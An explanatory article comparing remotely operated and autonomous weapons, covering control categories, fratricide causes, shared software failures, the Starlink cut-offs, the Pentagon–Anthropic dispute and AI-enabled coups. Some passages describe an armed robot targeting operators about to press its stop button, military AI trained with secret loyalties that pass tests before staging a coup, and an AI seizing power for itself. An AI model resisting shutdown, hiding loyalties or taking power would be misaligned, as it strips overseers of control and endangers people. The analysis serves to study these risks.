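# Could an armed robot turn on its operators? Remotely operated and autonomous weapons compared

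## Kinds of human control and the ways a weapon can turn on its own side

An armed robot is a weapon that moves, aims or fires with nobody on board. Examples include flying drones, robot boats, tracked vehicles with mounted machine guns, and missiles that search for their own targets. A crew steers and fires some of them over a radio or satellite link, while software runs the others once a person switches them on. Weapons that attack without anyone approving the strike have existed for decades, and governments still disagree about how to regulate them. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that a United Nations weapons conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 with two more years of expert talks planned and no decision on whether any new rules will be binding.

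Most events in which a weapon is said to "turn on" its operators involve no motive, although the phrase, which comes from talk about dogs and mutineers, suggests one. A drone might bomb its own base because an enemy had broken into its radio link, because a wire had shorted, because its software had mistaken the base for an enemy one, or, as in films, because the people there were about to interrupt its objective. The wreckage would look much the same in each case, but the remedies have little in common, since better encryption does not prevent a short circuit. Whether a remotely operated weapon is safer to own than an autonomous one therefore depends on which of these events the owner fears.

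### Who selects the target

People usually sort these weapons by what they leave for a person to do. The sophistication of the machine matters much less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. The most cited wording comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. That wording may change soon. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that.

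A remotely operated weapon is steered and fired by a person at a distance over a control link, the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands out and data back. The Department of Defense defines only the vehicle, as a platform "actively controlled by an operator who is not physically on the platform". With the American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, a crew in a ground station flies the aircraft by satellite, picks the target on a screen and releases the missile.

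A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, though software may find, track and rank candidates, time the shot and steer the last stretch of flight. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, the gunner locks the seeker onto a particular tank, fires and takes cover while the missile homes by itself. The operator may also select a "specific target group". The Pentagon counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a model of tank, so a weapon sent after any tank of a given model is autonomous.

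The United States defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the laws of war, uses nearly the same words. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed and radar emissions, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a generalized "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who switched it on therefore does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike and, as the ICRC stresses, may not know them.

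For the owner of an autonomous weapon, it matters a great deal whether anyone can still intervene. A person watches a supervised autonomous weapon and can stop it, in the Pentagon's phrase, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". One example is the Phalanx gun on warships, which in automatic mode detects an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire by itself. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, explained in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* that crews oversee ship defences of this sort but do not approve each shot. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can intervene after activation. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives onto it, and a landmine is a simpler one. Apart from mines, this class is small because, according to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons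 in use today have a human supervisor who can intervene.

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than their names suggest. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a military that is pushing AI into its weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's directive leaves them out. Such differences help explain why the Congressional Research Service wrote in 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development, while the ICRC called autonomous weapons a fact of contemporary conflicts the same year.

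Some weapons have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so their classification depends on which mode is in use. Others count as semi-autonomous only because of how crews use them. For example, a missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew fires it where the chosen target should be the only one in the seeker's view. The missile could still home on a friendly vehicle that has just driven into the same area.

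A person who fires a weapon can also decide less than it appears. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets is now a weapon system in its own right. The ICRC excludes tools that only advise a human from its definition of autonomous weapons. The US military may be shifting from human approval toward human supervision. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

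### Four causes of harm to one's own side

Loss of control is the broadest term in use. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses it to mean that a system no longer behaves as its human operator intends. For weapons, this has to mean the authorised operator, because a hijacked drone obeys the person at the controls even though its owners have lost control of it. Scharre divides effective control into predicting what the system will do and correcting it when it goes wrong. The White House's definition of "controllability" covers monitoring and correction. Once a fully autonomous weapon is on its way, its owner can rely only on prediction.

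Fratricide is an attack that hits one's own or allied forces, whatever the cause. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as an attack on people or things that the commander or operator did not intend to hit, so the term covers a bombed clinic as well as a bombed friendly tank. These terms overlap but are not interchangeable. A drone that loses its link and crashes in an empty field is out of control but has hit nobody. A pilot who mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy one and destroys it by remote control commits fratricide, even though the weapon worked exactly as commanded.

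The Pentagon uses the word "failure" for anything that goes wrong, including human error, coding errors, hacking, jamming (drowning out a signal so that the weapon cannot receive it), spoofing (sending a false signal that the weapon accepts as true) and decoys. This broad category suits test engineers, who have to try all of them, but it does little to explain why a weapon fired on its own side. Separating the causes by what each one requires of the machine is more useful for that purpose.

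| Cause | What must be true of the machine | Control types exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else commands it | It accepts commands over a link, or an intruder can reach its hardware or software | Remotely operated most of all; semi-autonomous and supervised while a link is open; fully autonomous mainly before launch or after capture |
| It malfunctions | A part or a line of code can fail | All |
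| It works as built but takes friend for foe | It has a classifier: software or a sensor rule that separates targets from everything else | Supervised and fully autonomous; semi-autonomous while homing |
| It pursues a goal that its operators stand in the way of | Its software plans toward a goal and has a model of its operators | Any type, if such software runs the weapon or shapes what the operator sees |

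Takeover means gaining the power to command a weapon. A remotely operated weapon gives outsiders a possible way in because it can do little without an open link. Taking over a weapon through its link is harder than jamming it, because the attacker has to send commands that the weapon accepts as genuine, while jamming only requires a strong enough signal. Removing the link closes that route, but an intruder can still alter the mission data before launch, plant code through a supplier, or capture the machine and fire it. A disloyal operator with a valid password could also take over the weapon. The White House sees the manufacturer as another possible source of takeover, and has told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's approval.

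Any weapon can malfunction, but the type of human control affects how long the malfunction lasts. In Scharre's account, a semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for approval, which gives the operator a chance to notice the problem. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon needs time to notice the problem, identify it and act, and the weapon may keep firing in the meantime. A fully autonomous weapon continues until it finishes its task or runs out of ammunition.

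Misidentification is different because nothing has broken. Autonomous systems do precisely what their programmers told them to do, as Scharre puts it, and they cannot depart from those instructions in a situation nobody foresaw. A purely remotely operated weapon has no classifier to fool, so the operator makes the mistake instead. Decoys and spoofing are harder to categorize. An enemy who makes a friendly column look hostile has turned the weapon on its owners without commanding it. This is closer to misidentification than to takeover, because the control link and the parts are sound and stronger encryption on the link would not have helped.

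A conflict of goals requires the most capable software of any cause. The software must plan toward an objective, predict what its operators will do, and conclude that they will get in the way. The Harpy and the mine are fully autonomous but have no such software, so exposure to this cause depends more on the kind of software in charge than on the type of human control. A planning system that supplies target lists to a human pilot could in principle mislead the pilot, even though the weapon would still formally be remotely operated.

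In April, a Congressional Research Service (2026) note on a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic reported that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use any frontier AI model, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, in autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to allow that use because he considered such models too unreliable. In June, however, the Pentagon announced that it was building a network of AI agents to support battle management and targeting, according to NDTV's story. On the public evidence, then, this kind of AI is closer to choosing targets than to firing weapons.

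### One robot, four explanations

A hypothetical tracked robot the size of a lawn tractor has a machine gun on a motorised mount, a camera, and a radio link to an operator two hundred metres behind it. Its software proposes targets in one mode and engages them in another. On patrol, the gun swings toward the robot's own squad. Someone presses the stop button before it fires, and an investigator then examines the robot.

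An investigator would probably start with the radio records, because they are the easiest to compare. The operator's console should have a list of the commands it sent, and the robot should have a list of the commands it received. If an order to turn the gun is on the robot's list but not the console's, that suggests an intruder sent it. If the order is on both lists, the investigator needs to talk to whoever was at the console.

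If it appears on neither, she would examine how the weapon moved. A mount with a shorted motor controller may well swing at one speed until it reaches its mechanical stop, and the soldiers are in its path only by chance. The software's log would show a command for one angle while the gun moved to another. Repeated bench tests may reproduce the fault.

A misidentification leaves different evidence. The gun moved as the software directed, it followed the soldiers as they walked, and the target record lists them as hostile. Replaying the same video through the same software should reproduce the error, on this robot and on every other robot that runs it, which makes a misidentification a more serious problem for the army than a faulty wire.

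A conflict of goals would be the hardest cause to establish. The motors would work, no stray command would turn up, and the squad may well be listed in the target record, so the incident could look like misidentification. In a conflict of goals, however, the gun's movement depends on what the soldiers are about to do to the robot. A single incident on patrol could not show this, so the investigator would have to rerun the scene many times. In some runs, a soldier would reach for a working stop button. In others, the same soldier would make the same movement after the software had received a signal that the button was disabled. If the gun moved only when the soldier was about to interrupt the robot, that would be evidence of a conflict of goals.

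A real incident may also have more than one cause. For example, jamming could cut the link, the robot could fall back to a mode in which it engages targets by itself, and its classifier could then make an error. Finding the causes also depends on records that a given weapon may not keep. A US Senate panel has approved legislation that would require records of target-selection data and logic, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Those records would help considerably in identifying classifier errors, but they would not reveal a forged radio command unless the robot also logged its radio traffic.

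People who worry about armed robots tend to focus on different rows of the table. Some worry that an enemy, a thief or a traitor could command the weapon. Others worry about what Scharre calls "mass fratricide", an accident in which large numbers of autonomous weapons turn on friendly forces before anyone can stop them. A third group worries about a machine that has a goal of its own and whose operators are an obstacle to it.

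## The view that the danger is whoever commands the weapon

The receiver on a remotely operated weapon checks that each command is well formed and, if the system is properly built, that it carries a code only a holder of the secret key could have computed. If the command passes, the turret turns or the missile launches. The check does not depend on who holds the key, whether the order is lawful, or whose soldiers are in front of the gun. For people who think the danger is whoever commands the weapon, this largely answers the question of whether it could turn on its operators. They reason that a machine has no will and so cannot turn on anyone, which means any such danger comes from the people who control it.

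On this view, the weapon's obedience is the problem. A sergeant ordered to shell his own barracks can check more than the password. He may recognize the officer's voice, he can see the barracks, and he can call someone else to ask. The weapon's receiver checks only the code, so anyone who steals the code can command the weapon.

However, many drones fly home or circle by themselves when the link drops, and that software can fail. A drone that flies the wrong way home has malfunctioned, and we can explain what it did without assuming it had a purpose.

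### Four kinds of usurper

An enemy starts without legitimate access, so he must steal a key, capture a ground station or find a flaw in how the weapon checks its commands. Better encryption helps against him but does very little against anyone who already has that access.

An insider already has authorized access to the weapon. Soldiers in many armies have fired on their own comrades, and a drone operator with the same intention could do so from farther away. The usual protection is to require more than one person to fire, as the United States does with its land-based nuclear missiles, where two officers have to turn their keys together. This takes time, and few armies would accept the delay for a small drone that has seconds to hit a moving truck.

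The supplier may be the company that built the weapon, wrote its software or carries its signals. It often keeps its access after the sale, because software needs updates and someone has to run the satellites.

A commander is the person best equipped to act against the state, since he has the login, the rank and a staff used to carrying out his orders. He doesn't need to forge anything, and the records would show only a valid order from an authorized officer.

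*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how advanced AI might concentrate power, has a similar list for automated militaries: a country's enemies, people at the companies that build the military, and rulers already in office, who would be staging a "self-coup". It also raises the possibility that a group outside any state builds a robot force from scratch, in which case the group would not need to seize weapons or turn them against their owner.

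### What differs from a rifle or a tank

Rifles and tanks can also be used by whoever holds them, but a thief has to reach a tank to steal it and can drive away only one at a time. Someone who takes control of a drone may be in another country. If the fleet shares a network, a software version or a set of keys, the access that gives him control of one drone may give him control of hundreds. An army can prevent this by giving every drone its own key, so that a thief with one key controls only one drone. But armies also have a reason to centralize control, because a centrally controlled fleet is easier to update and needs fewer people.

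A drone also has no crew aboard who could refuse an order. The crew of a Reaper sit in a ground station and can take their hands off the controls, but somebody else can then take over the console. A tank crew that refuses still has the tank, and can drive it away or park it across the gate. People on the ground can also reach a tank crew, but not a drone pilot a thousand kilometres away. In Moscow in August 1991, civilians climbed onto the tanks that the leaders of a coup had sent into the city and argued with the crews, some of whom changed sides.

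### How many people a coup needs

Soldiers' refusal to obey helped defeat the Algiers putsch of April 1961. Four French generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers with elite paratroopers, and for a day or two an airborne landing in Paris looked possible. President de Gaulle then went on radio and television to forbid every soldier to obey the generals. Conscripts across Algeria heard him on transistor radios, and many stopped cooperating. Some airmen flew transport aircraft to France, where the generals could not use them. The putsch collapsed within five days.

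The generals had plenty of weapons but ran out of people willing to operate them, and robots could remove that obstacle. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that an army of robot soldiers may tempt leaders to take over the government, and that the capability is a threat even while those leaders mean well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a check on governments that automation weakens. A government cannot antagonise its police and soldiers too much, or harm the people they come from, because they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do.

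The fullest statement of the argument comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Davidson is a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, and AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a long podcast interview about the paper, opens with how people stage coups without AI. Someone who wants to seize a state has always needed many others to cooperate, or at least not to resist. The paper gives three ways in which advanced AI could remove that need:

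- Leaders of a government or an army could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- People who build AI could give it a secret loyalty, for example in military robots that pass every security test and carry out a coup after an army has deployed them.
- A few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until they were strong enough to take power.

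Hardly any of this applies to today's remotely operated weapons. If every drone needs a pilot, a usurper with a thousand drones needs roughly a thousand pilots, and each of them can refuse. The number falls only when software does enough of the flying and aiming for one person to direct many machines. So the argument from consent is about autonomous weapons that follow orders, though people often make it about "robots" in general. Remote operation only moves the pilot who can refuse from a cockpit to an office, although it does make that pilot easier to replace.

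To reduce this danger, the paper recommends that AI companies write and enforce rules against using their systems for a coup, audit those systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several independent parties. It recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, watch the companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that no single hidden flaw or loyalty affects all of those systems.

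One objection is that robots still need people to refuel, rearm and repair them, and those people can go on strike. This objection has some force when applied to a long dictatorship but much less when applied to the coup itself, because coups tend to succeed or fail in days, and a charged battery and a full magazine may last that long.

Automation might also make some coups harder. A colonel cannot persuade armed robots to mutiny if they accept orders only from the capital. If the French army of 1961 had consisted of such machines, controlled from Paris, the rebellious generals would have had no forces to command. But the same control would make it easier for a president to seize power illegally, because the president would no longer depend on anyone lower in the chain of command. I think the argument is hardest to answer in the case of such a self-coup.

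Soldiers' ability to refuse orders has never been a reliable check on their commanders. In September 1973, Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende, six months after his coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44 percent. Every pilot and tank driver ordered to take part could have refused, but too few did to stop the coup, and seventeen years of dictatorship followed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the case as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover and notes that Allende could do little to stop the military from defecting.

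A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued in response to *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI with the seizure of power and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. This would make it very easy for a system with goals of its own to take power for itself. If that is right, the danger from whoever commands the machine and the danger from the machine's own goals are hard to separate once the software is capable enough. The two dangers stay separate with a remotely steered gun, because it has no software that could have goals of its own.

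*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that, in diplomacy, each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons. Its reasoning, which does not assume that the enemy's officers deserve trust, is that an officer may have some compassion and may disobey, while a fully autonomous system that optimises for military objectives has no compassion to appeal to.

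### Starlink and the power to switch weapons off

Suppliers have already used their position in a war. Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, carries video from drones to command posts in Ukraine and operators' commands to some of the drones. Ukraine has had official access since the full-scale invasion began in 2022. Russian troops have used smuggled terminals since 2023, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026). In the fall of 2025, a Russian drone unit began fitting Starlink antennas to large numbers of cheap fixed-wing drones, which let operators hunt moving targets 20 to 80 kilometres behind the Ukrainian front.

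The Insider's *No connection* recounts that on January 27, 2026, a drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. By January 31, Starlink terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour were being blocked. This limit disables fast attack drones but hardly affects terminals in trenches. On February 2, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a whitelist that would let only registered terminals keep working. Russian military bloggers reported on February 4 that frontline troops had lost their connection. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), a bulletin from a Polish research centre, dates the cut-off to February 5.

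SpaceX could probably have acted sooner, but Ukrainian forces had many more unverified terminals than the Russians did. In 2024 Fedorov warned that cutting off the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's own drones. Registration solved that problem, though imperfectly, by separating the two armies' terminals. Thubron reports in *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff* that Russian forces soon advertised for civilians inside Ukraine who would register terminals in their own names. Such a terminal would pass the check because the network can verify that it is registered but not which side its user is on.

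The effect of the cut-off on Russian forces is harder to judge. In *Russia's Starlink Setback*, retired Ukrainian general Ihor Romanenko told RFE/RL that they had largely lost the ability to aim attack drones effectively. The Insider reported that Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week. OSW was more cautious, noting that some Ukrainian sources disputed the reported advances and that by February 9 the Russians were sending the front large numbers of terminals for their own satellites.

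In February the supplier cut off Russian troops, who had no right to use the service, but in October the restrictions affected Ukraine, an ally of the side paying for it. On October 14 Ukraine's command reported that its drones were losing their connection above 160 kilometres an hour, and several operations failed. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026), which links the restrictions to a dispute between President Trump and President Zelensky. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reported that SpaceX had imposed the limits without warning at the White House's request. Ukraine had a lot to lose, because its drones had spent months using SpaceX's satellites to hit moving targets dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front, as Kuragina (2026) describes in *Tethered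 to Starlink*. A weapon's effective supplier may therefore be a foreign government as well as the company named in the contract.

No one reported in either episode that SpaceX had steered a drone. Switching a weapon off requires much less control than aiming it. A company that carries encrypted commands can drop them, delay them or refuse to carry them when the drone exceeds a certain speed, but it cannot write a valid command without the key. To turn a drone on its owner, the company would need either the key or its own code inside the drone, as well as some way of knowing where the drone was and what was below it. If a drone goes dead during a battle, its operators may be killed, but by the enemy rather than by the drone.

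The speed limit shows that switching off can be selective. Whoever set it could ground an army's fast attack drones while leaving its headquarters online, and so influence which attacks took place without being able to order one.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a supplier's power over software. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei, who doubted that the models were reliable enough for autonomous weapons, told officials that the company was not second-guessing how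 the military runs its operations.

At a meeting in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Congress created that label for adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

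Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. The argument was over who decides how the military uses AI. An internal memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable the model, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. Michael also told the court that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it is the most practical of the government's complaints, since a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's approval. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued more generally, from outside government, that a vendor that reserves control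 over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on its product.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The company had given evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has it. It cannot see what military users type. A deployed model does not change by itself. To alter one, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test before approving it for use. The ban on autonomous warfare was a contract clause that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that officials had kept negotiating with the company they portrayed as a saboteur, and concluded that they had punished it for its criticism.

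Four weeks later a federal appeals court in Washington decided a parallel case, under a different statute, for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national-security tasks (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The company acknowledges that it trains restrictions into its models. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that its conduct was what mattered. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and on November 18 the government opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not yet decided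 when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The two rulings are compatible as accounts of what a supplier can do. Lin looked mainly at the period after delivery, when Anthropic has no control over the model, while Katsas looked at the period before, when the company decides what the next model will refuse. On Lin's findings, Anthropic cannot even switch off a system in use, as SpaceX can, and the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 tells agencies to deny AI companies that power. On Katsas's reasoning, Anthropic could still deliver a model that declines certain work. But neither switching off a system nor limiting what it will do would let a supplier aim it. A supplier would have to train in a hidden loyalty that survived the Pentagon's tests, as in the scenario of the military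 robots, and nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had tried.

The case also shows a problem with the remedies against coups. Davidson and his co-authors want AI that will not help a usurper, but someone has to write the rules for what it refuses. If the company writes them, it gains something like the veto that Hegseth objected to, and if the government does, a president planning a self-coup can have them rewritten. Buying from several suppliers and letting outsiders audit the models would reduce the problem, because a usurper would have to corrupt more people, but it would not settle who has final authority to decide which orders are lawful.

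### Crewed weapons are stolen too

A sceptic can reply that none of this is unique to robots. In 1995 an unemployed army veteran stole a 50-ton tank from a National Guard armoury in San Diego and crushed dozens of cars before police shot him. The officers who led Chile's 1973 coup had no drones and did far more harm. If the danger is that people will misuse weapons, armies have always faced it, and they have guards, locks and courts martial to deal with it.

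Those who fear the commander answer that these protections depend on a thief having to be present and accomplices having to agree. The man in San Diego had one tank, and the police could follow it down the street. The Chilean officers needed thousands of people to join them, any of whom might have warned the government. A person who controls a fleet of armed robots may not need to be there or to get anyone's agreement.

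How far that answer holds depends on how the owner has built the fleet. If each drone has its own key and its own pilot, it differs from a tank mostly in being controlled from a distance. That is serious for the people underneath, but it does not increase the number of weapons in the wrong hands. If many drones take orders from one console, whoever takes over the console can command them all. The Starlink restrictions have already shown that a decision made on another continent can affect a large part of an army's drones at once, though only by cutting their communications.

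## The view that autonomy makes large accidents more likely

Many autonomous weapons can fail at once without anyone giving an order. If every drone in an army runs the same targeting software, they all share its flaws, and one change in the weather, the enemy's camouflage or the radio traffic may trigger the same failure in all of them. In the extreme case, which Scharre calls "mass fratricide", large numbers of weapons attack their own side. This could result from hacking, from an enemy who has learned to manipulate the software, or from an ordinary coding error alone, and none of these requires the weapons to have hostile intent.

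Scharre worries about how much harm an autonomous weapon does when it fails. He assumes that such weapons work properly and lawfully in most conditions, and he allows that they may fail less often than weapons under human control.

### Damage potential

Scharre uses the term damage potential for the damage a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it. It depends on the weapon's armament, ammunition and reach, the kind of target it looks for, how fast it attacks successive targets, and how long it takes before someone can correct the failure. A bomber that carries 40,000 pounds of bombs between continents has far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if neither has a supervisor.

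Suppose a supervised gun turret attacks a new target every four seconds, and its supervisor needs twenty seconds to see that something is wrong, work out what it is and press the stop button. By then the turret has attacked about five wrong targets. If it had needed approval for each attack, and the supervisor had noticed the mistake after the first, it would have attacked only one. A turret ten times as fast would have attacked about fifty in the same twenty seconds, so a supervisor adds little safety to a very fast weapon. Scharre compares the arrangement to a self-driving car at highway speed whose driver has a steering wheel but isn't paying attention.

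A failing weapon can also do harm without firing. If an armed robot stops responding to commands, its own side has to keep away from it, much as it would from an unplanned minefield.

### One faulty seeker in four weapons

To isolate the effect of human control, Scharre imagines the same fault in four weapons that attack radars. All four use the same kind of seeker, which homes in on radar emissions, and the fault makes some friendly radars look hostile. Two of the weapons exist, the American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles and then return.

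| Weapon | Who picks the radar | Time in the air | Wrong targets before anyone can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The aircrew, before launch | About four and a half minutes | One per launch |
| Harpy | The weapon | More than two and a half hours | One per launch |
| Drone that asks permission | A remote operator, for each attack | Many hours | One per approval |
| Drone that does not ask | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

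A crew has to fire a HARM at a known or likely radar. The fault matters only if a friendly radar is inside the seeker's narrow view during the missile's few minutes of flight, and if so, the crew can decline to fire another. A Harpy searches a wide area for hours, so it is much more likely to come across a friendly radar, and the people who launched it may be unable to call it back. The drone that attacks without human approval can go on to attack a second and third friendly radar, possibly thousands of miles from its base.

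The drone that needs an operator's permission to fire is the most informative of the four. It searches as widely as a Harpy, but Scharre puts its damage potential close to the HARM's because the operator looks at each target before the drone fires a short-lived missile at it. So on his account, a long search is dangerous mainly when nobody approves the targets it finds.

Two qualifications weaken this comparison. A single Harpy can hit only one wrong target, but a commander who launches forty before the first report comes back has forty faulty seekers in the air. Approval also helps only if the operator can see something the seeker missed. An operator who sees a photograph of a friendly radar may well refuse, but one who sees only the words "hostile radar" probably will not. In 2003 the crew of an American Patriot air-defence battery approved an attack on a British aircraft that the system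 had misidentified.

Launching a Harpy is already a decision to attack, whereas a government can send a reusable drone on patrol before any war has begun. During a crisis, a drone that can attack without human approval could correctly identify an enemy radar and destroy it when nobody wanted a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that the government responsible might be unable to give a convincing explanation for the attack or a convincing guarantee that it would not happen again.

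### A thousand weapons with one flaw

In engineering, a common-mode failure happens when one event or flaw disables several systems that were supposed to be independent. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators in 2011. The earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed topped the 30-foot flood wall and knocked out 12 of the generators. Having many generators gave little protection because most of them stood on low ground.

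The same thing can happen to weapons with identical software. Suppose each robot in an armed fleet of a thousand has a probability of 0.001 of failing on a given day. The robots might fail independently, for example because of loose wires, or they might share a software flaw that the day's conditions have a probability of 0.001 of triggering in all of them. The expected number of failures per day is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 in both cases, but the shared flaw makes all thousand robots fail on the same day.

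| On one day | Independent faults | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fail | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| Chance that exactly one fails | 36.8% | 0 |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all thousand fail | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

Over a year, the fleet with the shared flaw will probably look safer. With independent faults, the army loses control of about one robot a day, so its mechanics soon learn what goes wrong and how to fix it. With the shared flaw, the army has a 69 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 365) of getting through the year without a failure, and a 31 percent chance of at least one day on which every robot fails.

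Real fleets fall between these two cases. Even if the shared flaw accounts for only a tenth of each robot's risk, the chance that all thousand fail on the same day is 1 in 10,000, which is far higher than with independent faults. An army could reduce this chance by using ten different targeting programs, each in a hundred robots. If the programs' flaws were independent, the expected number of failures would stay at one. The chance that at least one program fails on a given day would rise to about 1 percent, but on nearly all of those days the army would lose control of only a hundred robots.

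Different suppliers may not provide that independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three rival companies' language models on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as causes. The figure probably exaggerates the problem, because any two sensible forecasters will both be wrong when something unlikely happens, and because forecasting is very different from recognizing tanks. More encouragingly, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models disagree about individual cases. A buyer could look for models that make different mistakes, though each extra one would need its own testing and updates.

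Scharre contrasts this with human error. One soldier may make a terrible mistake, but Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands will make the same mistake in the same way. This is generally right, but people's errors can spread too. On a July night in 1943, Allied gunners off Sicily shot down 23 American transport planes full of paratroopers after one gun opened fire and others joined in, but each gunner could still hear an order to stop.

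Shared failures have already affected military robots, and in the recent cases they mostly stopped the machines. Scharre recounts that all the computers failed on eight piloted F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. In May 2025, more than a dozen American drone boats running the same software shut down automatically because they were not following their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software's configuration, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*

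Heat can have the same effect as a software flaw. At an Army exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, AI tools greatly sped up target selection, but servers overheated and batteries ran down in temperatures close to 43 degrees, according to Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of another Wall Street Journal story.

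Requiring human approval can itself make many machines fail at once for the same reason. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of intersections in December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check first, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). With thousands of lights dark, many cars could need checks at once. An army that needs one office to approve targets for a thousand drones could have the same problem, and its officers would be tempted to approve requests without looking at them.

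### Normal accidents

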